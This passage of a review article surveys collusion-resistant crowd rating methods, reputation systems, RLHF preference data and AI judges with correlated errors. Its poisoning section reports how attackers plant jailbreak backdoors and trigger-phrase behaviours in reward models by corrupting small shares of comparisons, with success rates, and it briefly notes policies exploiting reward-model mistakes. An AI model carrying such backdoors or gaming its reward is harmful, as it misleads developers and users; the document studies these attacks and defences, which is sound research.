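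The table shows the average payment per shared item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme when a match is worth $1. Reliable raters are right 90% of the time. A "made-up key" is a shared list of answers, half of them yes, that is unrelated to the truth.

| What the other raters do | Payment for honesty | Payment for another strategy |
|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | $0.32 | −$0.32 for giving the opposite answer |
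| All always say yes | $0 | $0 for always saying yes |
| 20% answer honestly, 80% give the wrong answer | −$0.26 | $0.26 for giving the opposite answer |
| 20% answer honestly, 80% follow a made-up key | $0.06 | $0.40 for following the key |

In the third row, a reliable rater earns more by lying. If the colluders always give the wrong answer, this happens once they make up more than 44% of the other raters, slightly less than a majority. The fourth row shows that colluders don't need to know the truth. They could follow a key as simple as answering yes whenever the item's number is even. If the entire crowd followed it, everyone would earn 50 cents, more than the 32 cents for honest work.

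*Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) proposes an incentive scheme based on workers' votes, but acknowledges that the scheme doesn't account for workers who agree on an answer and all vote for it. One of its suggestions is to assume a maximum size for such a group and hire enough other workers to outnumber it, which a manager can't do without a reliable majority.

### The surprisingly popular answer

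Sometimes most raters are wrong but honest. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule for this case in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each rater answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The manager chooses the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 35% say that it isn't. Those who are wrong predict that 90% of people will agree with them. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people get this wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 83%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

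The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more raters give than the crowd predicted. It relies on the fact that people who know the truth can often predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake can't predict the truth. The rule can therefore work with a minority of knowledgeable raters and no trusted ratings, but liars can exploit it more easily than a majority vote among mostly well-informed people. Colluders can answer "yes" and predict that nobody else will, which makes "yes" look surprisingly popular. If the other raters answer as before, colluders need to be only a little over 15% of all raters to reverse the result.

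### Reputation over time

A reputation system uses feedback about participants' past behavior to decide how much to trust them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points to an old result in economics that people who deal with each other repeatedly may profit from building a false reputation. For example, a rater could give a hundred honest ratings so that a dishonest rating on something important is trusted.

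#### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, limit how much such a rater can gain. They consider a recommendation website that predicts a particular user's opinion of an item, such as a film, and updates the prediction as other people rate it. If the user later rates the film too, the site can work out whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to the user's opinion or further from it.

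Every rater starts with a budget of c/n, where the site's manager chooses both numbers. The budget grows when the rater's ratings improve predictions and shrinks when they make them worse. The site scales down each rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds the rater's budget. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do total damage of at most c, beyond undoing any improvements those accounts made. This limit holds no matter how many raters are honest.

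The site also ignores some useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the extra error this causes, per honest rater, is at most proportional to log(n/c). If c is 1, the logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand fake accounts and 13.8 for a million, so protecting against a thousand times as many accounts only doubles the bound. They also prove that any method with this protection must lose information in proportion to log(n/c) in the worst case. To protect against an unlimited number of fake accounts, a site would have to ignore everybody.

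The limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so it doesn't cover the additional harm if a false rating also changes how the site interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious gap because attackers can often predict how a recommendation program will react.

#### Christiano's systems

In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016), the computer scientist Paul Christiano proved guarantees for groups of honest users who don't know each other. In his model, each user repeatedly chooses one of M advisers, then sees how well every adviser would have done and can post the results for others. Dishonest users may post anything.

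The program keeps a record for each pair of adviser and user. If liars report that a good adviser failed them, the program stops offering that adviser to the liars, and the adviser keeps most of its standing with everyone else. The method guarantees that, over k decisions, the average honest user loses at most a constant times

√(k × (log(M)/h + log(1/α)))

more than if all honest users had followed the single best adviser from the start. Here h is the number of honest users and α, which is below one half, is their share of the crowd.

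For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 users are honest, there are a million advisers, and each user makes 1,000 decisions. With constants set to 1, the extra loss is about 118 for a user who learns alone, 41 with Christiano's method, and 8 if the honest users could identify each other and shared everything. Nearly all of the 41 comes from the log(1/α) term, which is the loss from finding out which of up to five camps to believe. The same logarithm appears in the number of trusted ratings needed to choose from a list of 1/α candidates, and here each user's own results serve as the trusted ratings.

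In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), two users, or a user and an item such as a restaurant, get a chance to interact in each round. If they do, each user receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ; otherwise, nobody learns anything. A program keeps a table of how likely each pair is to interact. Every entry starts at 1, and the program raises or lowers the entries according to the payoffs.

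After T rounds among N users, every group of honest users is guaranteed a total payoff within a constant times

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

of what it would have had by interacting only within the group. The guarantee holds for all honest groups at once, so people with different tastes can use the same system. If there are k rounds per user, each additional dishonest user costs the honest ones at most about ρk^(2/3) in total. No method can reduce this below about ρk^(1/2), because the honest users need that much experience to recognise a dishonest one. For 1,000 rounds per user and a ρ of 1, these are 100 and 32, ignoring constants.

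When α is 0.2, the average honest user's share of the loss is about 500 over those 1,000 rounds, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Over a million rounds per user, that share averages 5% of the largest possible payoff per round. These losses don't grow with the number of users if α stays the same. The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), also allows the quality of items to change over time.

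The 2014 paper lists several limitations. The program only accepts or rejects interactions that someone else proposes, so it can't pick the best of a hundred restaurants. It assumes verifiable identities, and it doesn't guarantee that honest users gain by following the rules.

Resnick and Sami's method and Christiano's both need people to find out later whether the advice was good. Someone who watches a film knows whether they liked it, but a company that buys labels for medical scans may never learn the right answers unless it pays an expert, and then it is relying on trusted ratings again. People also find out that advice was bad by acting on it, so these methods are a poor fit for decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous.

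### When the trusted ratings are wrong

Every method that works despite a dishonest majority relies on some trusted ratings, and those can be wrong too. In *SemStyle*, workers consistently missed a few gold questions, which the researchers revised or removed. They also created new gold from items on which all three annotators agreed, as CrowdFlower recommended. This is sensible when most raters are reliable, but if 80% of the crowd colludes on wrong answers and the rest are right 90% of the time, about 99% of unanimous answers will be wrong, and using the new gold will exclude the reliable raters. Gold chosen by a reward model is safer but still imperfect. For most of the datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tested, the model matched the human answer on more than 90% of the pairs it was most confident about. They suggest that experts check the chosen questions.

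Random errors in the trusted ratings are the easiest kind to handle. If a trusted rating on a yes/no item is wrong with probability e, the difference between how often a good and a bad candidate match the trusted ratings is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Telling similar candidates apart then takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many trusted ratings, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

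More ratings don't fix a bias. Suppose a trusted expert is consistently wrong about 5% of the items. A false answer key could copy all of the expert's mistakes and add errors on another 5% of the items. It would then be wrong on 10% of the items but agree with the expert as often as the correct key does. The harm is limited because any key that is wrong on more than 10% of the items must disagree with the expert more often than the correct key does. Adding a second expert who makes different mistakes would help.

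A dishonest member of the trusted group can do much more harm if the manager relies on single ratings. With strict crossing-out, one false rating removes the right answer. In the filter of Awasthi and colleagues, one false trusted label on a contested item would remove every perfect rater from the crowd. The dishonest member could also tell colluders which items the manager plans to check.

The manager can limit this by spreading the work. Suppose the trusted group has five people, one of whom always lies, and the other four are right 95% of the time. To compare the correct key with a false one, the manager picks five items where the two keys differ and has each person rate a different one. The correct key wins at least 98.6% of the time, because the liar has only one of the five votes. If the liar rated all five items, the false key would win.

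This works only if most of the trusted group is honest. If the manager knows only that at least one of the five is honest, they can use each person's ratings separately to choose a candidate. This gives at most five answers, and with enough ratings from each person, the answer based on the honest person's ratings will probably be right or close to it. The manager then needs another trusted source to choose among them.

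## Human preference data for training language models

Companies train chatbots partly on human comparisons, in which a rater reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better one. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the company trains a language model to imitate them. This step is supervised fine-tuning.
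2. The model writes several answers to each question, raters compare them, and the company trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to question x, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). TriTrust-PBRL uses the same function σ but adds a trust value for each rater. Standard RLHF has no such value, so it counts every comparison equally.

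Step 3 commonly uses the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. The training objective penalizes moving too far from the step 1 model, because a model trained too hard on the scores can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges steps 2 and 3 by training the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

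### Why one label per comparison can be enough

A reward model lets raters' judgments of one item inform the estimates for others. In the simplest version, the language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights can be fit to the raters' choices by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Every comparison gives information about the same weights, whoever made it and whatever the question was.

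For example, Llama 7B has 4,096 features. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 42,500 comparisons, or about ten per feature weight. Only one person labeled each comparison. Companies usually adjust the whole model in step 2, not just these weights, but the comparisons still all depend on the same unknown numbers.

Pooling also deals with lazy raters. Suppose 20% of raters are reliable and right 90% of the time, while the rest answer at random. A label is then right 58% of the time. Training the reward model takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons as it would with reliable raters alone, but each comparison needs only one label.

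Pooling doesn't help against raters who agree on something false. Their comparisons change the shared weights, which also changes the scores of answers those raters never saw. The closest theorem to this situation is Das and colleagues' result on regression with mostly adversarial sources, although it concerns predicting numbers instead of choices. With 4,096 weights and a fifth of raters reliable (α = 0.2), its formula requires about 100,000 reliable raters in a crowd of 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

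### How the theorems' assumptions compare with practice

Methods that tolerate a dishonest majority need to know which ratings came from the same person. A company can record the account behind each comparison, but public datasets often lack even account numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, say that rater IDs are not reliably available. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used HelpSteer2, a dataset that gives several judgments per comparison without identifying the raters. They treated each position in the list of judgments as one rater, so each of their six "raters" was a mixture of people.

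The theorems also require random assignment, so that raters can't choose what they judge. In HH-RLHF, the person who compared two answers also wrote the question. A dishonest rater could therefore create a category of questions that nobody else rated.

The number of ratings per rater is less of a problem. Huang and colleagues also used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, so each rater must have judged at least 46 comparisons on average. Meister and Valiant's method needs only three ratings per rater when α is 0.2 and reliable raters are wrong at most 10% of the time. But with random assignment, it also needs on the order of n³ raters for n comparisons, which is 1.1 trillion for a dataset the size of MultiPref. Giving each rater more work wouldn't be enough. If all 227 people had judged every comparison, each set of three comparisons would have 227 raters, while the earlier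 estimate was about 1,200 per set even for a collection of 1,000 items.

Raters' errors are unlikely to be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's stated opinions. They also hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, and that the usual agreement checks would miss this because the raters would still agree with each other. They propose tests but have not yet measured the effect.

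Trusted ratings are easier to get, since a company can ask its own researchers, but they are noisy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters in HH-RLHF, where chance agreement would be 50%. A company can still use noisy ratings to choose between reward models. Suppose two models disagree about some comparisons, and the better one matches the researchers on 62.5% of those. About 41 trusted ratings on such comparisons give a 95% chance of picking the better model, if the researchers' errors are independent.

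### What bad comparisons do to a model

Random errors do fairly little harm. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, and measured the average gap between the two answers' scores. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for a model with 2 billion. Swapping 33% of the labels is equivalent to two-thirds of the raters tossing coins, so the larger model kept half its gap with an α of about one third.

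The share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which is the standard quality check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 questions and used the reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best answer to each. With 50% of the labels swapped, which leaves no information about the original preferences, the picks were no better than random. That reward model's scores for its own picks still rose as it chose from more answers, so a company watching those scores would think that training was going well. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, which also contain errors.

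Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest score differences left most of it intact. The "crafty" adversary described by Kurve and colleagues, who lies only about hard questions, would therefore do more harm here than someone who lies at random.

#### Attacks on a narrow set of questions

An attacker may want to corrupt only some of a model's answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who wants the finished chatbot to give harmful answers whenever a question contains a secret phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. To create it, the rater adds the phrase to questions and marks the harmful answers as preferred.

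Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 of them, lowered the reward model's accuracy on questions with the phrase from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same even when 10% of the comparisons were corrupt. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attack had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons to still affect the final chatbot after step 3. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the chatbot is harder to change because the attacker can't choose or label the answers that the language model writes during step 3.

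At 0.5%, reliable raters outnumber the attacker by about 200 to one. The attack still changes the reward model because only the attacker has labeled questions with the phrase, so the reliable fraction among those comparisons is zero. Random trusted comparisons would not reveal the problem, since none of them would contain the phrase.

Later studies found that the damage varies a great deal. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) corrupted 3% of HH-RLHF to make models trained with DPO mention a particular company or political topic after a trigger phrase. They tested 22 models. The table shows how many percentage points more often some of them mentioned the target, averaged over four targets.

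| Model family | Parameters | Increase in mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 54 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 67 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 12 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Across all 22 models the increase ranged from less than 1 point to 82, and without the trigger most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. Fu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in training data, design and other factors, so a company can't predict how vulnerable its model is from the model's size. A more recent test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also gave uneven results. With 10% of the pairs corrupted, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 30% of new cases for one model and 7% for another, while both models improved on the ordinary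 benchmark.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who corrupt more than one step of post-training. When attackers corrupted only the examples for the first step, clean preference training afterwards removed nearly all of the effect. The effect of corrupting only the preferences depended on the training method. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, corrupting 2% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed every time under DPO, while corrupting 5% had little effect under PPO.

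Corrupting small amounts of both the preference pairs and the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests was much more effective than corrupting either alone. Under DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 of 4,500) and at most 1% of the preference pairs raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Under PPO, corrupting 2% of the refusal examples and 5% of the preference pairs also worked, although neither worked alone. A company that tested each dataset separately could conclude that both were safe.

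These results complicate the 2023 finding that 5% is enough under PPO. Rando and Tramèr also used the corrupted data in step 1, for simplicity, though they say their attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that step 1 may have contributed to the attack's success, but this is not certain because the two groups used different models.

All these studies simulate attacks by editing public datasets, and the largest model in any of them has 32 billion parameters. They don't show how often anyone attacks a real labeling project, or how well an attack would work against a company that filters its data.

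### Defences and the share of bad data they assume

Rando and Tramèr mention the simplest defence against the 2023 attack, which is to have one person write the question and a different, randomly chosen person compare the answers. An attacker with 5% of the accounts would then make about 5% of the comparisons on any kind of question, including those with the secret phrase, and honest raters would outvote them. This restores the random assignment that the theorems require, but it doesn't help if most raters are dishonest.

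*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a method that limits the damage from reversed labels without trying to find them. In a simplified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), where the model's preferences are a weighted sum of features, reversing a label changes that comparison's contribution to the training update by a fixed amount. This amount depends only on how different the two answers' features are, so developers can calculate it without knowing which label is right. The method discards the K comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if reversed, where K is the largest number of labels an attacker could have reversed. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead. Discarding works best when the attacker concentrates on the most influential comparisons.

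The table compares the assumptions of this and other theoretical work. Each guarantee includes a penalty that grows with the amount of bad data.

| Work | Assumed bad data | Penalty from bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At most K of N labels reversed | At most K/(N − K) times the largest influence of any remaining comparison, plus the error from discarding good data |
| Earlier theory for fixed datasets | A share ε of comparisons changed in any way | Proportional to √ε |
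| Theory for ratings that arrive one at a time | At most C of T labels reversed | Total loss proportional to C |

The second row describes work such as Mandal's *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024). The rate comes from *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which attributes it to earlier research and studies the same question for several AI agents learning together. The third row is a result from Ni and Lai's *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

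These guarantees are useful when bad data are rare. The factor K/(N − K) is 0.05 if an attacker reverses 5% of the labels, but 4 if 80% are false, and the company would then also have to throw away 80% of the data. √ε rises from 0.22 at 5% to 0.89 at 80%. In the third row, the loss per round never shrinks if a fixed share of the labels is false. None of the three methods uses trusted ratings, so by the permuted-copies argument none could have a useful guarantee against a coordinated majority.

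#### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Other methods learn which raters to believe while they train the model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start with a guess that each rater is right, for example, 90% of the time. For every comparison, they combine the rater's estimated reliability η with the language model's own probability p that the rater's choice was the better answer. The probability that the label is correct is

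w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. Each rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the process repeats. The table gives w for some combinations.

| Rater's reliability | Model gives the choice 80% | Model gives it 50% | Model gives it 20% | Model gives it 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
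| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

This is the method of Dawid and Skene with the language model in place of the other raters, so it works even when only one person has labeled each comparison. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each rater's true reliability, even when it is below one half, if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences exactly. Such a model is in effect a trusted rater who has judged every comparison, so the theorem assumes the information that was missing.

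In practice, the result of training on labels from a dishonest majority depends on the starting model. If that model rates both answers equally, every label starts with a w of 0.9, and training mostly follows the majority. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could defeat their method. They always started from models that already gave good answers, and the false labels in their controlled tests were random noise.

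The method helps under those conditions. It raised the win rate of one model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%, after correcting for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer. With the 227 raters of MultiPref, the gains were three to four points.

RGPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses Dawid and Skene's full model with "tie" as a third possible answer. It discards likely ties and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. It classed 29% of comparisons in MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a model trained with DPO rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, though results got slightly worse for a few other combinations of model and benchmark.

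Huang and colleagues don't assume a particular share of bad raters, but their method relies entirely on agreement, so a colluding majority would defeat it, as it does the original method. Their reliability estimates averaged 0.65 in MultiPref. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few comparisons, so a company that dismissed raters for low scores would mainly dismiss newcomers.

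### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for chatbots use the same kind of comparison. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a rating for each model, often on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Anyone can vote, and a high rank is worth money to the company behind a model, so some voters have a motive to lie.

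A small number of false votes can change a model's ranking. If a model has won half of 10,000 honest votes against opponents of equal strength, 300 false votes in its favour raise its odds of winning from 1 to 1.06 and its rating by about ten points. That may be enough to overtake a close rival, although 97% of the votes are honest.

The site hides the models' names, so the attacker must recognise which answer comes from the model they are promoting. They may recognise it by its style, and the company that built the model has an advantage here. Random pairing increases the number of visits an attacker needs. If the site picks two of 100 models for each question, the favoured model appears in only 2% of the pairs, and 300 false votes require about 15,000 visits.

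Screening voters is difficult because an attacker can build an excellent record by voting honestly on the 98% of pairs that don't include the favoured model. Comparing each account's votes with trusted ones would help only if the site checked the pairs with that model. The site could look for accounts that rate one model much higher than everyone else does, but some of those accounts would belong to people who honestly like it. An attacker could also avoid this check by using many accounts with a few votes each.

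### Honest disagreement

The theorems assume one true ranking, but people want different things from a chatbot. They disagree about how detailed answers should be, and about politics, religion and offensive jokes. A minority with different values looks like a group of colluders in the rating matrix, because its members agree with one another, differ from everyone else in a consistent way, and pass every attention check.

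Methods that estimate reliability from agreement treat such disagreements as errors. Suppose 60% of raters belong to one group and 40% to another. The groups agree on 80% of comparisons and have opposite preferences on the rest, and each rater follows their own group's view 95% of the time. If the majority's view counts as the truth, Dawid and Skene's method estimates that majority raters are 95% accurate and minority raters are 77% accurate. When three majority raters and two minority raters judge a disputed comparison and all follow their groups, the method assigns a 99.8% probability to the majority's answer.

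RGPO partly corrects for this. With its scaling coefficient set to 1, that comparison would have about 60% of the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues say their estimated "true preference" is a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer. But the model still learns the majority's answer, only less strongly.

Trusted ratings don't solve the problem, because the trusted rater has preferences too. If a company used list decoding on this crowd, it would get one reward model for each group, and a trusted rater would pick the one closest to their own views. Any careful person can be the trusted rater for photographs of dogs, but choosing one to judge how blunt a chatbot should be about religion means choosing whose preferences count. The company could instead find trusted raters from each group, recover each group's views separately, as Meister and Valiant proposed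 for student customers, and then decide openly how to combine them.

#### Should a company remove inconsistent raters?

A company can also check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 37%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

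In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but if that is the gap between two equal halves, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

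There is a good case for filtering out inconsistent raters. Someone who gives the same greeting a 10 and a 100 is adding noise to the training data, not expressing a minority value. The test doesn't compare raters with the majority, so a minority with firm views can pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter wouldn't single out one social group. Without filtering, ordinary averaging wouldn't cancel errors that lean towards leniency.

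One argument against filtering is that the consistency test may be unreliable. In the part of the study that tested different wordings, 100 raters supplied 673 pairs of ratings, or about seven each, so some people may have failed by bad luck. The 15-point rule may also favour severe raters, because two ratings between 90 and 100 can't differ by 15 points, while ratings near the middle of the scale easily can. Even a spammer who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. This bias could account for some of the link between consistency and severity.

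Inconsistent answers may also contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who sees good arguments on both sides may answer differently depending on which one comes to mind, and they would keep such answers but give them less weight. Of 44 cases in PRISM in which somebody gave clearly different scores to identical material, they classed 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as this kind of shifting judgment. Filtering for consistency also misses people who misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time, and colluders who follow a shared answer key.

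Nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. Until somebody does, it is probably safer to give these raters less weight instead of removing them, and to compare the results with and without them. Requests whose labels depend on whether these raters are included most need more raters, including people from groups that are likely to disagree.

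## AI systems as raters

A language model with its randomness turned off gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, so it would easily pass the consistency test that many human raters fail. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with MTurk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price of an MTurk label.

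A crowd of AI raters could therefore have a high α, but the theorems also require reliable raters to make mistakes independently, and AI raters mostly don't.

### How AI systems label training data

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and co-authors were the first to train a chatbot with AI feedback, in 2022. Their reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from human labels. In January 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models produce many kinds of training data themselves, including rankings of possible answers.

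For open-ended tasks, developers often give the AI judge a rubric, which is a list of yes/no criteria with weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual formula, in which the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for asking about medication, 2 for plain language and −4 for suggesting a wrong dose. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language but suggests a wrong dose and doesn't ask about medication would get (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3.

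Models can do several jobs in the same project. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o writes the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, grades answers with them. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes using a strong model to score research reports and training a separate judge to imitate its scores, because grading every report with a large model would take dozens of calls. A systematic mistake by the strong model could then pass to the judge, and from the judge to the model it helps train.

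### Human raters who use language models

Some ratings bought from people come from language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an older MTurk job in which workers summarised texts. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is three years old, and they say it is unclear how far it applies to other tasks, since summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot.

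Online surveys have the same weakness. Webb and Tangney's final check was whether participants' written answers made sense, and a participant who pastes in a chatbot's answers would pass.

Raters who use the same chatbot can decide a majority vote even when they are a minority. Suppose 46% of a large crowd use the same chatbot and everyone else is independently right 90% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong on a yes/no item, the wrong answer gets the chatbot users' 46% plus a tenth of the other 54%, or 51.4%, so the majority is wrong on essentially every item the chatbot gets wrong. If 33% use the chatbot, which is the lower estimate, the wrong answer gets about 40% and loses.

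### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose nine raters each get 10% of yes/no items wrong, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.09% of items. If they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 10%, the same as a single rater.

The table covers cases in between, where the raters all give one shared answer on some share of the items and answer independently on the rest. The shared answer is wrong 10% of the time.

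| Share of items with one shared answer | Majority of 9 wrong | Majority of 99 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | almost never |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Ninety extra raters help very little once a tenth of the answers are shared.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real models fall on this scale. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In three of the datasets, the model works out how sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts another. For these three, 100 people had already labeled each item, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the correct answers are fixed.

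| Dataset | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Prediction for independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing an answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction takes into account each model's accuracy and the fact that some items are harder than others.

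Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, the correlation between the models' errors (φ) was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. Ten human labels per item were worth four to six votes. However, Kohli drew these at random from the 100 labels, so they could not include a persistent group of colluders. Choosing one model per developer didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

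Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But the correlation was just as high on RewardBench, where the answers are not in dispute.

The Dawid-Skene method, which weights raters by their agreement, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple vote. A manager with trusted ratings could use them to pick the best of the nine models, which would beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four datasets.

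Larger comparisons also find shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The study didn't test people, who also fall for tempting wrong options, so these numbers alone don't show that models are more prone than people to shared mistakes. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

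*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but finding the correct answer would take a trusted rating on each disputed question.

AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

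### Shared mistakes and the 2016 bound

The theorem of Steinhardt and colleagues treats independent and shared mistakes differently. It guarantees a set of items at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀ worse than the best set. Collecting more ratings reduces ε but not ε₀, the largest difference in quality that reliable raters may miss.

If raters independently misjudge 10% of items, a good item has an average score of 0.9 and a bad item has 0.1, so ε₀ is 0. If they all misjudge the same 10%, every rater scores some bad items 1 and some good items 0, so ε₀ must be at least 1. That is the full range of the scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

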